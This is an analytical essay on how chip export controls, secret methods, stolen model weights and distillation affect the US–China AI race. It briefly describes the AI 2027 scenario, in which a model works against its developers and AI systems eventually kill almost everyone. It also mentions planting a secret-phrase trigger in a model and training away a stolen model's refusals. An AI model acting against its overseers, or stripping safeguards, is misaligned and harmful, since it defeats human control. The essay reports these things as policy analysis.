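The argument so far assumes that new methods reach everyone at once. Pilz and colleagues point out that this has become less true. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. When leading developers keep their methods secret, followers learn them only through leaks or by working them out independently.

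In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho asks whether a developer with a tenth of the compute could compensate in either of those ways. (Ho also considers distillation, which raises separate issues.) A gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, since a technique that both can use leaves the gap at tenfold.

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to take risks on unusual methods that save compute. The leaders have more to lose when a method fails, because their training runs are much larger. But they can also run many more experiments and pay more for talent. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies with a lot of compute produced most of the best-known advances, including scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer,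 the network design that nearly all such models use. Ho therefore thinks the leaders will probably innovate faster than the followers.

Developers can sometimes copy a new method quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers made their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a follower that learns a new method still has to start another training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in that time. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if copying were enough.

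Ho concludes that these developers probably can't fully make up for a tenfold shortage, although another breakthrough like reasoning models might change that. The AlphaFold case also suggests that secrecy has limited benefits. If competitors usually work out a method within about six months, even perfect security can delay them only that long.

### Methods that work best at scale

The lag formula also assumes that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* made this assumption in its main results because its data suggested that exceptions had made little difference. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the assumption by experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

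Researchers trained small language models with older and newer techniques and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. Most individual changes, such as a different way of adjusting the weights, improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with a Transformer and adding the other improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

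The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two at a more demanding level of performance, the gap widened from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They calculate that it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Extending the trend to a typical leading model of 2023, with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, they estimate a 352-fold gain from switching to an early Transformer. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text also helped larger developers more, with a 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Everything else they included contributed a factor of 2.6.

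These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. A developer using only 10<sup>16</sup> operations would have seen about a 20-fold gain over the same period, less than the improvement in hardware.

A country short of chips would therefore gain less from the same method. Suppose that the gain from a method doubles whenever compute rises tenfold. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute gets about 62% of the leader's gain, so even with identical methods, its disadvantage in effective compute is eightfold instead of fivefold. In the earlier example, this raises its lag from 8.4 months to 10.9.

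Stealing the method is also worth less than in the simple model. If the leader's secrets triple its own effective compute, a follower that steals them multiplies its effective compute by only 1.85 and makes up 3.2 months, compared with 5.7 in the simple model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. A country that had reached that limit would gain nothing from another stolen method until it had more chips.

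Chips also help developers discover such methods. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the most valuable ideas may look unimpressive in small tests. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer that can't run large tests will discard some good ideas and waste money on bad ones.

These results also cast doubt on the growth rates in the table. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout. The apparent progress comes from using one good design with increasing compute. A country that couldn't increase its compute wouldn't get these gains, even if it knew the design well.

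Gundlach and colleagues ran very small experiments, though. Their largest Transformer had 29 million weights, and Kimi K3 has nearly 100,000 times as many. Ho objects that they extrapolate their results to about five orders of magnitude more compute than they tested. Their analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Chinese developers train at scales much closer to the American frontier than to these experiments, so the disadvantage of having fewer chips may be modest.

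Better training data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large share of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article from the Dwarkesh Podcast, tried to separate the effects of data and model design by combining older and newer designs with older and newer public datasets. The newer datasets were larger and much more carefully filtered. Better data apparently contributed more than better designs, although the article cautions against simply concluding that work on models mattered much less.

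If that is right, a country with few chips is better off than Gundlach and colleagues suggest, because much of the work of choosing and cleaning text takes people and ingenuity. Ho also thinks data are a better explanation than scale for why models kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew. But nobody has shown that better data help small and large developers equally, and developers increasingly use other models to generate their training data, which takes chips.

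### Can researchers replace chips?

A country might also try to make up for missing chips with more researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how far that is possible. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate:

growth in A = θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F(K, L)<sup>λ</sup>

F is research effort, which combines compute for experiments (K) with researchers' labour (L). The exponent φ reflects whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, λ accounts for duplicated work, and θ sets the overall speed. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well K and L can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes and careful thought can replace experiments, but if it is below 1, they are complements and extra researchers soon run out of useful work without more compute.

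Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and employees are good substitutes.

In the first version of the model, σ came out at 2.58. At that value, if compute and labour count equally at the start, a developer that loses four-fifths of its research compute could keep up the same research effort with about 2.2 times as many researchers, an increase China could probably manage.

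The second version counts experiments near the scale of the best current models instead of raw compute. It divides a company's research compute by its training compute, so a company that trains its models with ten times the compute needs ten times the research compute to run as many of these experiments. The estimated σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers can't make up for missing experiments.

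The two versions disagree because computing became cheaper, but models grew so quickly that frontier experiments became more expensive, even relative to salaries. In the first version, companies bought more computing as its price fell, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. In the second, they spent a growing share of their budgets on frontier experiments as the price of each one rose, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

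The second version fits better with Paino's account and with Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, but the data behind it are worse. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI has since reported that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. But if the first version were right, adding the size of the training runs shouldn't have changed the answer so much.

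The answer matters more once AI systems do the research. L then includes AI systems as well as people, and better algorithms let a company run more of those systems on the same chips. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress could keep accelerating without new chips if φ + λ is greater than 1. If they are complements, φ alone would have to be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of AI systems doing AI research, leaves the question open. It doesn't cover shortages of experimental compute, which it says could hold up progress.

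Substituting better software for chips would help a country with few chips, but less than it first appears, because the AI systems doing the software research also run on chips. The leading country could run several times as many of these systems.

### How controls on a dangerous ability wear out

These models describe competition between developers at or near the frontier. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report, considers how long governments can keep a dangerous ability from everyone they don't trust with it. The argument goes in steps:

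1. Once somebody has demonstrated an ability, others can usually reproduce it more and more cheaply, because chips get better, training takes less compute and the know-how gets around.
2. Each actor compares that cost with what the ability would be worth to it. As the cost falls, more actors find the ability worth acquiring.
3. Governments are willing to let only some of them have it. The gap between the demand and the access they will tolerate grows, and so does the burden of enforcement.
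4. The burden may eventually exceed what the governments can sustain.

Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Sytsma finds that they fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of those conditions.

Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to reproduce, the cost falls tenfold a year, and three untrusted actors would pay $1 billion for it, 30 would pay $100 million and 300 would pay $10 million. If the authorities can monitor 100 actors, they lose control after about 18 months. An export control that made the ability five times as expensive would delay this by 8.4 months, the same delay the lag formula gives for a fivefold shortage of chips. Enforcement that could cover three times as many actors for the same money would add 5.7 months.

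Sytsma therefore treats export controls and rules on cloud access as ways to gain a limited amount of time. Governments can extend that time by choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. They should use it to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models become common. For a biological weapon, these might be synthetic DNA or laboratory equipment.

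Gundlach and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, because if the biggest efficiency gains go to developers with the most compute, costs may fall more slowly for small actors than the headline rates suggest. But all of this assumes that each actor has to reproduce the ability itself. If somebody publishes a model that has it, the cost drops almost at once to that of the few chips needed to run it, and controls on training no longer help.

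A government could instead try to slow the fall in costs by restricting research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers this as part of an international agreement to restrain AI, under which inspectors would track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. So few people can advance the frontier that a secret programme would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. The plan would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. Barnett also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas smuggled chips are only difficult to recover.

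### Guarding chips or guarding secrets

In the lag formula, whichever control protects the larger ratio matters more. Ho treats the compute gap between frontier companies and their poorer competitors as roughly tenfold. Secrets would matter more than that only if American methods were more than ten times as efficient as Chinese ones. In that case, the two gaps together would put Chinese developers at least 16 months behind at Ho's central growth rate, much further than most measurements of the lag suggest. So chips are probably worth more in total. But a government also has to consider what it could lose at once, and a single well-placed employee can steal a method much faster than smugglers can double a country's chips.

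The access and performance effects are a reason to prefer chip controls if the aim is to keep a lead. If the aim is to deny a rival a particular ability, neither chip controls nor secrecy works for long, and secrecy helps mainly by slowing the fall in the cost of that ability. Sytsma's framework gives no reason to prefer either control, since both make the ability more expensive to acquire.

If the most important methods work best at scale, chips matter more and secrets matter less, at least against a thief with few chips. Whitfill and Wu ask whether researchers can replace experiments. If they can, a rival can work around a chip shortage and also rediscover American methods, so export controls and software security both lose value. Otherwise both gain value, because a rival that can't run large experiments has more reason to steal the results.

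An American developer could settle much of this by comparing its own secret methods with the best methods Chinese companies have published. It would train models both ways with several amounts of compute, up to perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is 1% of a 10<sup>26</sup> run. The difference in the compute needed for equal results would show how much compute the secrets save. If the difference were well below the gap in chips, or grew quickly with scale, guarding chips should come first. If it were as large as the gap and about the same at every scale, guarding secrets should come first.

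The comparison would have to include post-training, where the public evidence is thinnest. It wouldn't show how fast a rival could find the methods for itself. That would require studying how much less researchers discover when their compute is cut, which Ho also suggests. Ho thinks some AI researchers may already have good answers to questions like these. If they do, their employers are probably trying to keep those answers secret.

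## What is a stolen model worth to a country short of chips?

A country that steals a finished model skips training, the step that a chip shortage makes hardest. It still needs chips to run the model, and how many depends on what it wants the model for. It could use the model for one dangerous act, such as an attack on a power grid, or deploy it widely in offices, factories and the army. It could also use the model for AI research, or study its weights to learn how the developer made it.

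| Use of stolen weights | Chips needed | How far chip controls limit it |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous act | A few servers, for hours or weeks | Hardly at all |
| Wide deployment | Hundreds of thousands or more | A great deal |
| Faster AI research | Tens of thousands or more to run the AI researchers, plus whatever their experiments take | Considerably |
| Study of how the model was made | Few to read its design, more to test what the thief learns | Little at first |

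### From three servers to a million agents

A stolen model with 2.8 trillion weights, as many as Kimi K3, would take up 1.4 terabytes if the thief stored each weight in four bits, or half a byte.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could just hold the file. But a running model also needs memory for the text that each user or agent is working on. A group of 24 chips, or three ordinary servers, has 1.92 terabytes and leaves about 500 gigabytes for this. If the group serves 100 agents at once, each gets about 5 gigabytes. The number of chips needed is then:

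chips = 24 × agents ÷ 100

If each group of 24 chips can serve 100 agents, a million agents need 240,000 chips. The 100 is the least certain number in this estimate, because it depends on the model's design, the length of the tasks and how fast the agents have to work. A million agents would need 960,000 chips if each group could serve only 25, or 60,000 if it could serve 400.

Three servers, with 24 chips in total, may be enough for a single dangerous act, and no export control will keep that few out of a country the size of China. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that hadn't yet reached users. If the whole $1,000 went on chips rented at $2 an hour each (an assumed price), it would pay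 for all 24 for about 21 hours.

But GLM-5.3 is free to download, so nobody has to steal a model to do this. A theft adds to the danger only if the closed model can do something that open ones can't. Stealing a model also frees the thief from the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, director of RAND's Meselson Center, explained in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that a developer can't monitor a model that somebody else is running, and that a thief can train away its refusals.

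China's supply of chips would limit how widely it could deploy a stolen model. Assuming Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling, China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it gave a quarter of that to the stolen model, it could run about 2 million agents in this example. Running nonstop, each agent would work as many hours a week as about four full-time employees, so together they would work the hours of nearly 9 million people, or a little over 1% of China's workforce. The United States could run about seven times as many agents with the same share of its chips.

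The real gap is probably wider, because those totals measure only raw computing speed. Running a model also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips exchange data, as Jason Li of Epoch AI explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Newer chips are much better at both. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while its computing power grew 2.6 times. If a country began the year with 10% of both but couldn't buy the newest chips, and its capacity to run agents therefore grew only 2.6 times, its share of the world's capacity would fall below 6%.

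American controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, add to the problem. Heim told ChinaTalk that they probably limit running models more than training them, although he didn't think the official documents gave this as a reason for the controls.

A country short of chips might not want to use a stolen model for everyday work. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. Their figures imply roughly 33 million to 170 million agents at once with today's most capable models, but about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model. With the chips needed to run one agent on a top model, China could therefore run between 11 and 57 on a model it already has. The stolen model would have to be much better to justify running so many fewer agents, which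 is plausible for hard research or hacking but not for answering customers' questions.

The thief could distill the stolen model into a smaller one that needs fewer chips per agent. The thief could then run more agents, but the number of chips would still limit how many.

### Reasons to think theft is worth less than it seems

In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee goes through the reasons for stealing a frontier model and finds several of them weak. Banerjee calls the post hastily written.

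A state short of chips that stole a model probably couldn't make money by selling public access to it. Its costs would be higher than OpenAI's, and OpenAI could win customers back by releasing its best model. The state might instead sell the stolen model to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but the buyer would face the same shortage of chips.

Public use would also reveal the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any suspicious service to see whether it runs on stolen weights. A state that wanted to avoid a diplomatic crisis would therefore have to limit the model to organisations it trusts, further restricting its deployment.

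Stolen weights also reveal little about how the developer made the model. Banerjee thinks a thief would learn the architecture but not much else. The file doesn't include the training data, the order in which the developer used it, or a record of failed experiments. But the thief might get research secrets by asking the model about them if the developer trained it on internal documents, or if it goes on learning while employees use it. A commenter on the post doubted that current models can provide much information about their own training, but thought the weights might yield clues about the training data.

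Banerjee adds that anyone who can steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too. This is a fair point about a hacker who can reach most of a company's network, but a weaker one about an insider who can reach only one set of machines.

A model is still much easier to use than most stolen technology. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim compared AI secrets with the blueprints that thieves have taken from ASML. The blueprints aren't enough to build a chipmaking machine, because experienced technicians teach much of the work in person. He thought this kind of hands-on knowledge mattered less in AI, which is a younger field. It hardly matters for stolen weights, since a thief can run the model without understanding how it was trained.

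Banerjee also argues that frontier weights aren't worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. A wider gap would make a stolen model worth more to China.

A stolen model also goes out of date quickly, because its developer will soon have a better one. When Rodriguez raised this, Nevo said that how much it matters depends on what the thief wants. An outdated model is less useful in economic competition between countries, though Nevo thought a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. If the model can help someone do something terrible, its age doesn't matter, because a newer model elsewhere doesn't make it less dangerous.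 Nevo's estimate of "years" now looks too high for China, whose own models are months behind, but it may be right for a country with no leading developer.

These arguments are persuasive about models already on sale. Stealing one would save China some months, but China would learn few of the developer's methods and would still lack enough chips to use the model everywhere. The arguments are much less persuasive about a model that the developer is keeping for its own research.

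### A stolen AI researcher

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model may not be worth much more than a released one unless it greatly speeds up research. If OpenAI had an unreleased model that made its research five times as fast, a country that stole it could use it to speed up its own research and might leap ahead of its competitors.

The theft of model weights is a central worry in Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on the race to build superhuman AI. He argued that trillions of dollars of American investment would not matter if China could steal the weights. He most feared a theft just after a developer had automated AI research, because China could then automate its own research at once, however far behind it had been. The United States would lose its lead just when it most needed time to make sure the new systems were safe.

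Chips would still give the United States an advantage after such a theft. Suppose an American developer has a six-month lead over a Chinese developer and 3.5 times the compute, and its model makes its research five times as fast. The Chinese developer then steals the model. Parrack estimates that having 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so with the same model the Chinese developer would work at 5 ÷ 1.9, or about 2.6, times the American developer's pace before it had the model.

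| | Progress in the year after the theft, in years at the old American pace | How far behind China is at the end |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | 5 | |
| Chinese developer with the stolen model | 2.6 | 5.7 months |
| Chinese developer without it | 0.5 | About 12 months |

In this example, the theft wipes out the American lead on the day it happens, and the advantage in chips then restores almost six months of it within a year. That is some comfort if the competition lasts for years, but much less if the decisive events come soon after research speeds up, because the lead is smallest then. A six-month lead also matters more when research moves five times as fast, since the American developer makes about two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time.

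The example assumes that the model speeds up research in the same proportion on both sides. If AI researchers and experiments are complements, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, the thief gains less, because it would have plenty of AI researchers but too few chips to run the experiments they proposed.

A single stolen research model could also undo the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes the United States can "lock in".

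### How much compute AI research takes

OpenAI's figures give some idea of what it would cost to use a stolen model for research. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that the median member of its research staff uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. For the heaviest users, the figure is up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

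At the assumed rent of $2 an hour, $2,400 a day would pay for 50 chips running around the clock. A thousand researchers each spending that much would use 50,000 chips, or 2.5% of what China had at the end of 2025. The true number could be lower, because OpenAI's list prices presumably include a profit. It could also be much higher, because a few heavy users pull the average well above the median. In August, when the median was a little over $600 a day, one researcher in ten was using more than $7,000. If the average is four times the median, a thousand researchers would need 200,000 chips, not far short of the number needed for the million agents in the earlier example.

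A Chinese national project could find 50,000 chips, and probably 200,000, but it might not be able to keep up for long with the growth in coding-agent use at OpenAI. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures this growth at API prices, which are what outside developers pay. Five more doublings would raise the number of chips needed from 50,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's data centres together have about 1.7 million chips' worth of computing power, so OpenAI can't sustain this growth either unless its agents come to need less computing power. When the growth stops, the developer with more chips will be able to sustain more agent use.

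These figures leave out the experiments. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI called compute "another gating factor" and said it might matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips assigned to certain Astra training experiments fell by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, which suggests that OpenAI had plenty of other work waiting for them. A country with far fewer chips would constantly have to choose between running more copies of the stolen model and running the experiments those copies had designed.

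It is also doubtful that stealing one of today's models would give a country the equivalent of more researchers. In OpenAI's November figures, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% for checking on training runs, but only 25% for writing complex code for running models. In the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and they still set the research priorities. A thief would therefore get many fast assistants that need skilled people to direct them, and China has such people.

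OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, or even comes close, the model it uses internally will be worth far more to a thief than any model it has now.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is fictional. It appears in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They meant it as a forecast, so it shows what a group of well-informed people thought likely at the time.

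In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best developer, the fictional company DeepCent, is six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain. China responds by pooling its chips and researchers. Its spies believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. So the leadership has to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. Banerjee also says a thief might get only one chance, but expects that there may be many, because security is hard.

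China waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, an unreleased OpenBrain model that roughly triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. The US government retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has already isolated its main data centre from outside networks.

The theft brings China level only briefly, because OpenBrain uses its larger supply of chips to build better models. By the autumn DeepCent is about two months behind. OpenBrain is by then making a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, so two months is a large lead, but DeepCent is still close enough to frighten the Americans. When OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model is working against them, the people in charge have to decide whether to slow down with DeepCent so near. In one of the scenario's two endings they don't slow down, and the AI systems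 eventually kill almost everyone.

According to the paper, a theft would shrink the lead enough to make the leader reckless, even though it wouldn't put a country short of chips in front. Most arguments about export controls concern other kinds of damage, and a larger stock of American chips doesn't prevent this one.

China's shortage in the scenario is also relative. AI 2027's companion *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have the computing power of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Twelve percent of that is 12 million, which would be enough to run 50 million agents in the earlier example. A country can have a small share of the world's chips and still have plenty for a research project, if the total keeps growing and its share doesn't shrink too much.

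At the end of 2025, the group behind the scenario published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier one had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The revision did not address the theft, but it implies that a model like Agent-2, which still needs people to direct it, would be less valuable to steal. A thief who believed the new forecast and expected only one chance would have more reason to wait for a later model.

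## Does copying models through their answers undo the chip controls?

A rival that can't steal a model's weights can still collect its answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The American developer's chips produce those answers, so a country short of chips might leave the most expensive work to American companies and copy the results. How much this helps depends on which costs distillation saves.

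### What the student learns from the teacher

In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probability that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 20%, the student learns both numbers. A paying customer sees only the word the teacher chose. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore describes today's version as training on synthetic data, in a February 2026 essay for Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

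After collecting the teacher's replies, a developer throws out the bad ones and adjusts the student's weights to make the remaining ones more probable, token by token. This is supervised fine-tuning, an early part of post-training. Replies that include the teacher's reasoning are usually the most useful, because they show the student how to break down a problem. The teacher can also write practice tasks, clean up other training text or grade the student's attempts.

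Much of the saving from copying is in human labour. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which American developers then train on. Beren Millidge argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese developers get material of similar quality from American models for far less money. Copying also saves some trial and error, especially in fields where the student model can hardly solve any problems yet and needs worked examples to get started.

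Copying a model through its answers doesn't spare the copier the large reinforcement-learning runs that follow. In reinforcement learning, the student model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens the steps that led to success. The attempts have to be the student's own, because another model's attempts don't show what the student gets wrong. Lambert points out that generating them takes most of the computing in this kind of training. The copier also needs chips to pre-train the student and to run it for users.

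Besides shrinking their own models this way, developers openly distill other companies' models where the terms allow it. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that this was legal, whereas doing the same with answers from GPT or Claude would not have been allowed. The rules meant to protect American models therefore push some American developers to distill Chinese models instead.

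### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. In June, Anthropic made the same accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, collected the figures that October in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

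| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | What Anthropic thinks it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |

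The four companies used about 49,000 accounts between them. The figures cover different periods, and Alibaba's exchanges took only about six weeks. SCSP gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, but the four rows add up to 45.35 million. The smaller total seems to come from adding Alibaba's figure to the "over 16 million" that Anthropic gave for the other three companies combined.

All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. But some of its evidence is specific. Anthropic says that it traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

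On 8 September 2026, the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired this way. Their most important claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

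The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the answers but not how much the answers improved their models. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may mean the updates, but some of the dates still don't fit.

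Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. The reporters found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, as China tried to offset the chip controls.

### The denials

Alibaba did not immediately respond when reporters asked about Anthropic's letter, but the Chinese government has responded on behalf of the whole industry. In July, the Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and told the United States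 to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to the Associated Press report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use.

Saying that everyone distills weakens a denial of having done it, and it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. The Commerce Ministry made a better argument in July, that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. A developer needs time to collect answers, train on them and test the result.

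### How much copying adds

SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because test scores can't separate what Chinese developers copied from what they worked out themselves. On its chart, the gap was narrowest in January 2025, more than a year before Alibaba's alleged campaign.

Researchers can sometimes tell that one model learned from another. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues propose a way to measure this, partly by looking for models that misidentify themselves. Some Chinese models have called themselves Claude, for example. Epoch AI describes another method that compares the words and phrases models overuse. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. These methods can suggest which model another one learned from, but they don't show how much it improved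 as a result.

Experiments can measure the gain directly, at least for small models. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion weights, on worked solutions from three commercial models. They tested it on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
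| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The teacher's reasoning helped enormously on the easy problems, but on the hard ones it helped only slightly more than a list of correct answers did. The student seems to have learned a way of working that was enough for school problems, but not the ability needed for the harder ones. Even the large gain on the easy problems may be partly superficial, because the student scored below 1% before training, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in a usable form. Kimi K3 has nearly a thousand times as many weights as this student, so it might learn much more.

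DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models is better evidence about larger students. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI reports that the student with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on MATH, close to R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 33.8% on GPQA.

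In that case, copying reduced the pre-training compute needed for the GPQA result several-fold, and for the MATH result a hundredfold or more. Epoch AI's Anson Ho suspects that such figures depend too much on the choice of test. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its method, so it can account for at most a sixfold saving there. Ho's "weak guess" is that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. That is the best independent estimate available, but he calls the evidence patchy.

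Reinforcement learning complicates the estimate. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pre-training, whereas distillation can transfer new reasoning. If so, copying gives a student model something it would struggle to get by practising alone. But all but one of the small models compared in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gained more from reinforcement learning than from distillation. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to start from. Millidge says this was less efficient and the result slightly odd, but it shows that copying isn't essential.

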